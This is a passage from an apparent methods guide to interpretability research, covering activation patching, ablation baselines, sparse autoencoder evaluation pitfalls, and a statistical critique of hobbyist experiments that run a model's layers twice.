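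The 40% threshold now indicates little about a model's size, because many models with 3 or 4 billion parameters score well above it. Tools for very large models have also improved. *vLLM-Lens*, a 2026 announcement of software from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes testing three lie-detection probes on Kimi K2.5, which has 1 trillion parameters, in under five minutes on 16 data-centre cards. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the software was 8 times as fast as the standard Hugging Face library and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens, although the developers had optimised it for the computers they tested it on. It offers fewer kinds of experiment and works only on the residual stream.

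Some questions seem to need models of this size. The developers cite a study that found signs that Kimi K2.5 recognised when it was being evaluated, but did not find them in smaller models. Renting 16 cards at $2 to $8 each per hour would cost $32 to $128 an hour. It is less clear whether most researchers have moved to larger models. *NDIF*, a 2026 abstract for neuroscientists, still says most studies of artificial networks focus on small ones, but this is the service's own description, not a repeat of the survey.

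### Libraries and ready-made features

Hugging Face's Transformers library contains the reference code for most open-weight models, but the names and layout of their parts vary. Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens in 2022, after leaving Anthropic to do independent research, to give researchers one set of names for reading and changing activations. Older versions rebuilt every model in TransformerLens's own code, so adding a model was slow and could introduce errors. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a version that wraps the Hugging Face code instead and supports about 9,000 models. A test suite compares its outputs with those of the original models. Larson, a software engineer, had become the main maintainer two months before the announcement.

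SAELens, by Joseph Bloom, David Chanin and others, trains SAEs and loads published ones. Neuronpedia, a website founded by Johnny Lin, lets visitors browse the features of published SAEs. For each feature, it shows the texts on which the feature is most active and often an automatically written description. Visitors can also steer some models from their browser, so they can look for a promising feature before setting up any hardware.

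### How quantisation can change a finding

A 4-bit model's activations may differ considerably from those of the original. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) measured this by rounding the weights of two models while leaving their SAEs unchanged. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its activity before rounding and its activity after rounding, on the same text, had a correlation above 0.9. The table also shows the change in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text.

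| Bits | Features surviving in Pythia-70M | Change in perplexity | Features surviving in Gemma 2 2B | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

Both models gradually lose features. The claim that perplexity can miss the damage rests mainly on the Gemma results, which should be treated with caution. Even before rounding, Gemma's perplexity was 459 by one method and 46 by another, while a model of this size would normally score below 20 on this text. Duan notes that cutting the text into short blocks inflates the first figure, but the second method should largely avoid that. Something else in the set-up, such as a missing start token, may have impaired the model, and rounding an impaired model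 could improve its predictions by accident.

The 4-bit figures are probably also too pessimistic for the models people download, because Duan used simple rounding and common 4-bit formats limit the error more carefully. Lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the share of Pythia features that survive at 6 bits from 62% to 80%.

Studies of overall performance can give more favourable results. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half of the weights in the attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. SAEs trained on the original models still reconstructed the pruned models' activations almost as well as newly trained ones. However, the study tested pruning, not quantisation, and good overall reconstruction doesn't show that each feature still responds to the same texts.

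A researcher who used a 4-bit model can repeat the main measurement at 16 bits on a sample of the prompts, using a rented GPU or NDIF if necessary. The most direct check of a claim about particular features is Duan's correlation on identical text.

### Rewritten weights and rounding errors

Before each attention or MLP step, many transformers rescale the residual stream and multiply it by learned factors. The old TransformerLens loader merged these factors into the next weight matrix by default:

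(stream × factors) × matrix = stream × (factors × matrix)

TransformerLens' old loader also removed the average from everything the layers write to the residual stream. These changes simplify some analyses and leave the output probabilities the same, but they alter the activations in between. A probe or steering vector made with one loader may therefore work badly with another. According to the migration guide, the new loader keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the old processing, so a notebook can produce different activations after its author switches. Since comparing output probabilities won't reveal the difference, the researcher has to compare activations with the reference code at the layer under study, and publish the loader settings with the result.

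Loaders can also overwrite a model's settings. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* presents a GPT-2 model without the usual rescaling steps. A reader who shared code for loading it into TransformerLens had to change a constant in every layer, because the library replaced the model's own value, which would have restored the rescaling. Comparing the loaded model's outputs with those of the reference code would probably have exposed the problem.

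Even two correct programs can produce slightly different outputs because they round at different points. This matters most in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, because a tiny difference can change which ones the token goes through. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the error in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002 in tests on Mixtral at 16 bits. It recommends leaving the weights unprocessed or using higher precision. A researcher can test whether such errors matter by running the unmodified model at two precisions and checking that the reported effect is much larger than the difference between the outputs.

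### Wrong prompts, positions and layers

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, the chat template, with special tokens that mark each speaker's turn. A model often still writes fluently when a script leaves these tokens out or uses another model's format, but it may refuse fewer requests or continue the user's message instead of answering it. An experiment on refusals could then measure the effect of the wrong format. Some scripts also add the start token twice, because both the template and the tokeniser supply one. The simplest check is to convert the final tokens back into text and compare that text with the output of the model's official template.

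The prompts can also differ in the wrong place. Schacht's introduction to mlxterp patches activations between "The capital of France is Paris" and the same sentence ending in "London" to find where Llama 3.2 1B retrieves the capital of France. A language model reads from left to right, so its activations are identical in both runs up to and including "is", where it predicts the capital. The experiment can show how the model processes the word "Paris", but not how it recalls the fact. A better pair would end at "is" and name two different countries. Printing the difference in activations at each position would reveal the mistake.

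Layer numbers cause similar confusion. Hugging Face's list of residual streams begins with the token embeddings, so entry 10 is the output of the tenth layer, which is layer 9 when layers are numbered from zero. Neighbouring layers often give similar results, so a chart may look plausible even when every label is off by one. To check, the researcher can add a large vector at the chosen layer and confirm that the layer's output changes while everything before that point stays the same.

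An update can break working code. Until version 4.54 of Transformers, each layer of a Llama or Qwen model returned a bundle whose first item was the activations. The new version returned the activations directly, so code that still took the first item could select the first prompt in a batch and discard the rest without an error message. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. nnterp, a library that gives NNsight users the same names across many models, detected the change on the first day because it tests every model on loading. It checks that activations have the expected shape, that attention weights add up to 1 and that interventions change the output. Dumas describes these tests as sanity checks that can miss subtler bugs. Researchers who write their own code can run similar tests after every update and publish their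 library versions so that others can tell which behaviour the code relied on.

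## Testing an explanation against controls and baselines

A script can run as its author intended without testing the explanation. To test the claim that one attention head makes a model continue ABABA with B, a researcher has to change the head's output and show that the prediction changes for the proposed reason, not because the change damaged the model. Claims about the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) need a different comparison, usually with an untrained network or dictionary.

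### The patching score

As in the comparison of ABABA and CDCDA, activation patching copies an activation from a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, into a corrupted one, on which it doesn't. Lan and colleagues define the effect as the resulting change in F, which can be any measure of the model's output. To make different prompts comparable, researchers often divide this change by the gap between the two original runs:

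normalised effect = (F(corrupted run with the patch) − F(corrupted run)) ÷ (F(clean run) − F(corrupted run))

F could be the logit of B minus the logit of D. Suppose F is +4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, and copying one head's activation raises it to +1. The effect is then 3 and the normalised effect is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5, so the head alone restores half of the drop caused by the corruption. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that rate chatbots' answers, uses a similar scale for patches in the opposite direction, where 1.0 means that patching one component removes the model's entire preference for the better answer.

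An activation patching score only reflects components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence shows where it stores the language. Comparing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" shows what determines whether the model retrieves the city or the country. A component that behaves the same way in both runs scores zero, even if the model could not answer without it.

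The choice of F also matters, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore trust logit differences most, but these can mislead too. On the corrupted prompt, the model usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that merely damages the model will tend to lower that answer's logit and improve the score. In the example, the rise from −2 to +1 could come entirely from D falling by 3. Looking at the two logits separately would reveal this.

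### Necessity, sufficiency and minimality

Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary to maintain that behaviour. The two tests can give opposite results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with pairs of components that work like logic gates.

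| How two components combine | Restoring one in the corrupted run | Corrupting one in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs both | No effect | Behaviour breaks |
| Either one is enough | Behaviour returns | No effect |

A researcher who runs only one of these tests can therefore miss both components of a pair.

A sufficient component may also contribute less to the output than it seems to. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in one layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring only the neuron's saved activation brings back "Prize", because that activation already includes the information the head copied. Only the test for necessity shows that the model also needs the head.

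Backup heads can partly compensate for an ablated head. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablation would make a head that normally adds 3 to the logit difference appear to add only 0.9.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified single-block network, that neither the effect of patching a component nor the effect of ablating it limits the other without further assumptions. Patching adds the difference between a component's outputs on two prompts, whereas ablation removes its output on one prompt. If several components each carry enough of the difference to flip the answer, patching any one of them will flip it, but removing any one may have no visible effect because the others remain.

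Even when every component in a proposed circuit has a large patching score, the circuit may contain more than it needs. Lan and colleagues therefore add a minimality condition. If the mismatch is how far the circuit's behaviour differs from the full model's, then for every component k in the circuit:

mismatch of the circuit without k > mismatch of the whole circuit

Without some condition on size, the entire network would count as a circuit for everything it does. Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge that researchers often don't claim to have found the smallest circuit. They suggest weighing performance against size, and consider recovering 80% of the model's performance with 1% of its components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. Some attention heads make the correct answer less likely, so a circuit that leaves them out can appear to outperform the full model.

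*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns these ideas into three statistical tests. The circuit should perform as well as the full model and contain no redundant connections, and the model should fail without it. The induction circuit passed two of the three tests in their strict form. A circuit for completing Python function documentation passed the test for redundancy. Published circuits can evidently be useful descriptions without meeting all three criteria.

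### What replaces an ablated component

Ablation doesn't need a second prompt, but the researcher still has to choose a replacement for the component's output. Common choices are zero (zero ablation), the component's average output (mean ablation), and its output on another, randomly chosen prompt (resample ablation).

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe two ways that replacing a component's output can harm a model's performance. It deletes information about the current prompt, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It may also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Later layers might then treat the prompt as a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Replacing the output with zero can also cause spoofing, because the model isn't trained to treat zero as "no information". *How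 Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value. That study used zero ablation for its main experiments, then repeated them with averages from corrupted prompts.

To estimate how much spoofing matters, Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component's output. A constant contains no information about the current prompt, so if another replacement that also contains none does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John".

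| Method | Least possible damage as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with patching from a prompt with other names |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean ablation | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample ablation | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

By this account, spoofing caused most of the damage under all three common methods. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently from patching (last column). Mean ablation did better on both counts, but it still seems to have overstated the typical component's importance about threefold.

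Mean and resample ablation can also disagree. Resampling averages the effects of many replacements, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out, while mean ablation inserts one average activation. Suppose a head outputs −2 on half the prompts and +2 on the rest, and the next step turns negative numbers into zero. With mean ablation, that step receives 0 and outputs 0. With resampling, it outputs 0 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 1.

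### A head that mattered only under zero ablation

A spare-time study of Gemma 2 2B shows how much this choice can matter. The author, a first-time poster on LessWrong, wanted to find a feature for the induction behaviour and trace it to a single attention head. They trained an SAE with 16,384 entries on the output of layer 12, which took four and a half hours on a gaming graphics card.

Each of the 2,000 prompts contained a random opening, the token pair A B, a short gap and then A again. The author chose the feature with the largest increase in activity from matched controls to these prompts. A language model labelled it as detecting the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase, a label that fitted examples such as "not too hot, not too cold". The author then ablated the heads in layer 12 one at a time and recorded how the feature's activity changed.

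| Head in layer 12 | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

With zero ablation, head 3 in layer 12 (L12H3) seemed to drive the feature. Head 6 affected the model's task accuracy most but had much less effect on this feature, and the confidence intervals for the two heads did not overlap. The author had half drafted a post about a circuit of one head and one feature before trying mean ablation. With mean ablation of head 3, the feature's activity rose slightly, and no head in the layer changed it by more than about 14%. The published post reported the disagreement between the two ablation methods instead of the circuit.

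Finding the problem required rerunning the experiment with a different replacement value, a small addition to a project that took about 15 hours of computing in total. Using more prompts would only have narrowed the confidence intervals around the same misleading number.

The two methods test different things. A head's output on a given prompt can be written as:

output = average output + deviation from the average

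Zero ablation removes both the head's average output and its deviation from that average on a given prompt, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Suppose the feature's activity is normally 10 and the head's average output contributes 6 of that on every prompt. If the head's output never varied, it would carry no information about the prompt, but zero ablation would still cut the activity by 60%. Mean ablation would leave it at 10. The post attributes the disagreement between the two methods to the model reacting unpredictably to a value that never occurred in training. A large constant contribution is a simpler possible explanation, which could be tested by measuring how much the average output alone activates the feature.

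The mean-ablation result doesn't completely rule out head 3 either. The author took the average over the same repeated sequences used in the test. If the head sends a similar signal whenever it detects a repetition, the average contains some of that signal, and mean ablation doesn't fully remove it. Averaging over the matched controls would avoid this. The experiment also left out heads in earlier layers, whose output reaches the same residual stream, and could not rule out backup heads. The result therefore undermines the claim that head 3 drives the feature, but doesn't show what does.

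When the author ablated head 6, another feature in the same SAE, one that responded to parallel phrasing, fell by about 30% under both methods, which makes it a better candidate for follow-up. The post cites Li and Janson as finding that the three common methods differ by a factor of 3 to 10, but their figures compare each method with the best constant, not with one another.

The study also controlled for the number of features removed. Ablating the 5 highest-scoring features lowered accuracy on the task by 2.6 percentage points, and ablating the top 50 lowered it by 10.1. Ablating 50 random features lowered it by less than 1 point, so the number of features removed doesn't alone explain the loss. With SAEs trained from two other random starting points, ablating the top 50 lowered accuracy by 18.8 and 12.2 points. The effect appeared in all three SAEs, but its size varied almost twofold and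 the features were numbered differently in each.

### Explained variance

Researchers commonly judge an SAE by how closely it reconstructs the activations. The standard score is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction. A score of 0 means the SAE does no better than always answering with the average activation. Some software instead calculates a separate ratio for each activation and then averages the ratios:

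alternative = 1 − average of (squared error ÷ squared distance from the mean)

The formulas look similar but can give very different results. Take four invented activations of one number each, with a mean of 10:

| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |

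The standard formula divides the average error of 1 by the average distance of 50.5 and subtracts the result from 1, which gives an explained variance of 98.0%. The alternative averages the ratios of error to distance. That average is 0.505, so the explained variance is 49.5%. The alternative gives much more weight to activations near the mean, where even a small error is large relative to the distance.

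Forgetting to subtract the mean makes the denominator the average of the squared activations, which is 150.5, and raises the score to 99.3%. The reconstruction is the same in all of these calculations, so a figure such as the 0.85 reported in the Gemma study is hard to compare with other scores unless they were calculated with the same formula.

### The k-means result and its correction

Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote the patching guide, ran into both problems in a weekend experiment on Pythia-70M. He was a research scientist at Apollo Research doing this as a side project, so it was not the work of an independent researcher. He published it in *StefanHex's Shortform*, his series of short forum posts, and warned that he had not checked it to the standard of a paper.

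SAEs can rewrite Pythia-70M's 512-number activations as a sum of about 100 dictionary entries and still explain most of the variance. Heimersheim had initially taken this as fairly solid evidence that activations really consist of a few features added together. But activations might merely form clusters, in which case a method with no notion of adding features should do well too. He tried k-means, which works as follows:

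1. Choose a fixed number of starting points as cluster centres.
2. Assign each activation to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the activations assigned to it.
4. Repeat until the centres settle, then replace each activation with its centre.

Clustering resembles an SAE that can use only one dictionary entry at a time. Heimersheim used 4,096 or 16,384 clusters to match the dictionary sizes of published SAEs. In the original version of the post, clustering explained up to 90% of the variance, and only SAEs with more than 100 active entries explained as much. One reader called this result concerning.

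Josh Engels tried to reproduce the result and got only 60%. He also doubted it on theoretical grounds, because an SAE that can combine several entries should do at least as well as clustering, which uses one. In his own trial on GPT-2, an SAE with 4 active entries had roughly matched k-means. Heimersheim had published his code, and Engels found the line that did not subtract the mean. With Heimersheim's formula, Engels's figure rose to 72%, still below the original post's, so the formula explained only part of the gap between their runs.

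Heimersheim agreed that he had forgotten the mean and posted new calculations.

| Layer | Clusters | Without subtracting the mean | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 | 88.9% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 16,384 | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 80.4% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 16,384 | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The larger error involved the SAEs' scores, which Heimersheim had taken from Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia used results from SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. SAEBench averaged the individual ratios, whereas he had calculated the clustering scores as a ratio of averages. The SAEs therefore looked worse than they would have under his formula. Engels and Adam Karvonen, one of SAEBench's developers, helped him find the mismatch.

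When the same definition of variance explained was used for every method, k-means explained 72 to 87%, which was comparable to basic SAEs but below the better ones, which often exceeded 90%. Heimersheim rewrote the summary to say that the result was not evidence for or against SAEs, and kept the old text in a comment so that readers could follow the discussion. He also found that the two definitions gave roughly proportional results across SAEs in the same layer, so rankings are probably safe as long as they don't mix the two.

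Even after the correction, explained variance is not strong evidence for features. A method that assigns each activation to one cluster still explained 87% of the variance in one layer. Another reader repeated the comparison on GPT-2 and got about 87% for clustering and 95% for an SAE with 32 active entries. Heimersheim also tried clustering random data and got a tentative 70 to 85%, but told readers not to trust the figure because he had not checked the code. If it is correct, much of the score would reflect the number of clusters rather than anything the model had learned.

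### Good reconstruction without the right features

A real model's true features are unknown, so an SAE's dictionary can't be checked against them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore used synthetic activations with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was the sum of about 20 of them. As in real text, some features occurred far more often than others.

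They then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each a dictionary of 3,200 entries and the correct average number of active entries. For every true feature, they looked for the dictionary entry that pointed in the most similar direction. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the features the SAEs found were among the most frequent.

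When every feature was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the others still recovered almost none, but TopK had no such advantage on activations from a real language model. The invented data also lacked correlations between features, so the percentages don't show how many features an SAE misses in practice. The results still show that an SAE can score reasonably well on reconstruction while its dictionary is mostly wrong.

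### Features in networks with random weights

Researchers who can't check features against a known list can still check whether an untrained network yields similar ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to probes on BERT. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied it to SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of the random models had the weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained weights.

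Automatically written labels for 100 features per SAE were scored by whether a language model, given the label, could tell if the tokens marked in other texts were ones that activate the feature. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped on the largest Pythia model and were more clearly separated on smaller ones.

Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which each token received a new random vector every time it occurred, and the resulting features scored close to chance. Together, these results suggest that features from an ordinary random network score high because the network still starts from the same vector each time it processes a given word. An SAE can therefore find a feature for that word even though the network has learned nothing about its meaning.

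In a LessWrong discussion, a researcher who had worked on SAEs replied that the automated labelling explained much of the similarity. If a feature is active on a single token, a language model can easily label it and predict where it will be active. The researcher found three examples from random networks in the paper's appendix, and all three were single-token features. Anthropic had trained an SAE on a random one-layer model in 2023 and found many single-token features, but could not make much sense of the others.

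Measurements by Heap and colleagues support this reply. They calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained models, this spread increased in later layers, as expected if features became more abstract, but in the random models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The current title attributes the problem to the automated scores, which fits the evidence better because the SAEs did find different things in trained and random networks.

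A feature that activates only on the word "nature" might look just as interpretable in a network that was never trained on text. Someone who finds an interesting feature can therefore report how many different tokens activate it, along with its labelling score.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Another baseline keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which sets how active each entry is, and a decoder, which holds the vectors the SAE adds together. Korznikov and colleagues fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, they let each decoder vector change but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

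They compared these versions with a fully trained SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For the classification test, they picked the single entry that best identified a concept, such as a text's sentiment, and measured its accuracy. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. For the editing test, they replaced some entries for one city with those for another. A good edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

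| SAE | Explained variance | Classification | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder close to random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

An accuracy of 0.721 is well above the 0.50 expected from guessing, but only 0.029 above the 0.692 reached by an SAE with random decoder vectors. The random SAE can score this high because some of 73,728 entries will match a concept by chance. On the automated labelling test, the SAE that stayed close to its random start scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained one.

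Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. Their abstract compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each test, and no single baseline did that well on all of them. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for classification, and 20 of 30 for editing. Each version had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that there was no difference.

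The milder baseline is also less random than it sounds. A vector that starts at right angles to a true feature can turn until its cosine similarity to that feature reaches 0.6 and still have a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point. The baseline's strong editing score may therefore reflect partial learning. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.691 and the editing score to 0.681. The stricter baseline, an SAE with a completely random decoder, did much worse at editing than the trained SAE.

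The editing test had little power to detect an effect of training in layer 19 of Gemma, where the trained SAE scored 0.512 and the random ones about 0.49. A researcher who tested only that layer might mistake the similar scores for evidence that training made almost no difference to the features.

Each of these SAEs took about 12 hours to train on a data-centre card. Renting a card for that long would cost roughly $24 to $96, which is affordable for a single project but not for a search over many settings. Training a small SAE on a gaming card costs less, and keeping the decoder fixed takes only a minor change to the training code.

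### Feature absorption

A feature can pass these comparisons and still have a misleading label. SAE training penalises total activity, so it favours dictionaries that need fewer active entries. For example, one entry might be active on words that begin with S and another on the word "snake". Reconstructing "snake" would normally require both, but training can build the "begins with S" direction into the vector for "snake". The "begins with S" entry then stays inactive on "snake", even though the model still represents the word's first letter. Researchers call this feature absorption.

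To find the gap, the researcher has to start from the concept, list many words that begin with S and count how many activate the general entry. Reading the texts on which the entry is most active won't reveal the gap, because they all contain such words. Lan and colleagues recommend checking recall this way, then intervening to find out whether absorption caused the misses. Without these checks, someone might ablate the general entry, see no change on "snake" and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter.

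### Controls and the errors they catch

| Control | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Patch in both directions | Overlooking components that work only together or can replace each other |
| Report the logits of the right and wrong answers separately | Mistaking damage to the wrong answer for recovery of the right one |
| Repeat a zero ablation with an average from control prompts | Crediting a head with an effect of its constant output or of the value zero |
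| Ablate equally many random components | Mistaking general damage for a specific effect |
| Score every method with the same code | Mistaking a difference in formulas for a difference in performance |
| Run the method on a copy of the model with random weights | Crediting the model with structure already present in the text |
| Scramble a probe's labels and retrain it | Trusting a probe that can fit any set of labels |
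| Train an SAE with a random decoder | Crediting training with matches that a large dictionary produces by chance |
| Measure how often a feature responds to its concept | Missing cases that another feature has absorbed |

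## Measuring an effect: the case of repeated layers

A claim about how much a change improves a model's performance can be wrong even when the code is right, because a test with few questions gives an uncertain score. In 2024 David Noel Ng, a hobbyist with no research affiliation, found that a language model scored higher when it ran some of its layers twice. Ng published the finding in March 2026, and other hobbyists soon tried repeating layers in smaller models. Most of these hobbyists used 50 questions or fewer per task, so it is hard to tell which of their gains were real.

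### Running a block of layers twice

Ng had noticed that chat models could answer messages written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Ng also knew of Goliath, a 120-billion-parameter model assembled from blocks of layers from existing models. Some of Goliath's layers received input from later layers, which never happens in training, yet it wrote coherent text. In *LLM Neuroanatomy*, Ng (2026) suggested that early layers translate a prompt into an internal form, middle layers work on it, and late layers translate the result back into words. If so, a second pass through the middle layers might improve the result without training.

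Ng describes each configuration with two numbers, i and j. The model runs its layers, numbered from zero, up to j − 1, then jumps back to layer i and continues to the end:

0, …, j − 1, i, …, last layer

For the 80-layer model Qwen2-72B, the configuration (45, 52) runs layers 45 to 51 twice without changing the weights. Each token then passes through 87 layers instead of 80, so generating text takes about 9% more computation.

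This is possible because each layer only adds to the residual stream. If x is the stream before the block and F(x) is everything the block adds, then:

one pass: x + F(x)

two passes: x + F(x) + F(x + F(x))

The block calculates its second contribution from the updated stream, so the result can differ from doubling the first. But layer 45 receives a stream that layer 51 has already changed, which never happened in training.

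An 80-layer model has 3,240 possible blocks, or 3,241 configurations including the unchanged model. Ng tested them on two RTX 4090 gaming cards, using a quantised copy of the model. To keep each test short, Ng used 16 difficult arithmetic problems, such as cube roots of very large numbers, and 16 emotion questions. The model answered the arithmetic problems without showing any working, and Ng gave partial credit for answers with most of the digits right. For the emotion questions, the model read a dialogue and rated the strength of four feelings from 0 to 10. Repeating layers 45 to 51 offered the best compromise between the two tasks.

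### A test on questions Ng had not used

When thousands of configurations are tested on 32 questions, some will score well by luck, so Ng needed a held-out test. The Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face ranked open-weight models on six benchmarks, provided one. Ng's modified model, RYS-XLarge, ranked first.

| Benchmark | Subject | Score with repeated layers | Relative change | Change in points |
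|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 79.96 | −2.05% | −1.7 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 58.77 | +2.51% | +1.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition maths | 38.97 | +8.16% | +2.9 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 17.90 | +2.58% | +0.5 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 23.72 | +17.72% | +3.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 49.20 | +0.31% | +0.2 |
| Average | | 44.75 | +2.61% | +1.1 |

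Ng announced the result on the technology forum Hacker News in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (dnhkng, 2026). He wrote that performance improved on all the leaderboard's benchmarks, but the table shows that the model became slightly worse at following instructions.

The leaderboard was still a much better test than the 32 questions. Ng had chosen the block by its scores on arithmetic and emotions, not on the six benchmarks, so the search could not have inflated the benchmark scores. The benchmarks also cover different tasks, which makes it less likely that repeating the block helped with only one kind of question.

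A held-out test removes the bias from selection, but not the sampling error, which comes from using a limited number of questions. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if we drew another set of similar questions. For a share p of correct answers on n questions:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Researchers usually look for a difference of about twice this standard error, which chance alone would exceed about 5% of the time.

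The MATH benchmark has 1,324 questions, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, and the gain of 2.9 points is about 1.6 standard errors. MuSR has 756 questions. The leaderboard rescales MuSR scores so that guessing gives zero, which makes differences look larger. The MuSR gain of 3.6 points corresponds to roughly 18 more correct answers, or about 0.9 standard errors.

These calculations probably overstate the uncertainty. The two models share all their weights and answered the same questions, so they probably got many of the same ones right and wrong. A question-by-question comparison would account for this. Without one, the leaderboard gives reasonable evidence of a small average improvement, but weak evidence about any single benchmark.

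By March 2026, the top four models on the leaderboard were all descendants of RYS-XLarge. This adds little evidence about the repeated layers, because a descendant's score also reflects any further training. To separate the two effects, someone would have to give the original 80-layer model the same further training and compare the scores.

### Testing the best candidates again

Ng's second study, on the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B, searched more widely, trying combinations of several blocks as well as single blocks. A beam search kept the best 24 combinations, extended each with another block and repeated, testing 3,024 candidates in all. Ng also trained a small prediction model on 4,643 measured results, used it to rank 2 million other configurations and tested the top 100.

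All these searches used the original 32 questions. Ng then retested 397 of the best candidates on larger sets of 120 arithmetic problems and 139 emotion questions, with each set scored from 0 to 1. Four stood out because no other candidate achieved a higher total score with as few extra layers.

| Layers run twice | Extra layers | Change in arithmetic | Change in emotion | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
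| 33 | 1 | +0.018 | +0.095 | +0.112 |
| 31 to 33 | 3 | +0.021 | +0.097 | +0.118 |
| 30 to 34 | 5 | +0.028 | +0.098 | +0.126 |
| 26 to 33 | 8 | +0.028 | +0.101 | +0.129 |

On the search questions, the best combination of blocks gained 0.240 in total and the best single block gained 0.210. On the larger sets, no candidate gained more than 0.129. Gains usually shrink like this when luck helped the top candidates, because the luck doesn't carry over to new questions. Part of the drop may also come from the larger arithmetic set, which had a smaller share of cube roots.

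None of the four combines several blocks. A combination with the highest total on the larger sets would have appeared in the table however many layers it added. The elaborate searches therefore seem to have found configurations that suited the original 32 questions particularly well. Ng similarly recommended simple blocks near the middle of the model.

The figures in the table are probably still slightly too high, because Ng picked these four from 397 candidates by their scores on the larger sets, which were therefore no longer fully held out. A set of new questions would give an unbiased estimate. The arithmetic gain is also small, since an increase of 0.028 on 120 problems is equivalent to about three more fully correct answers.

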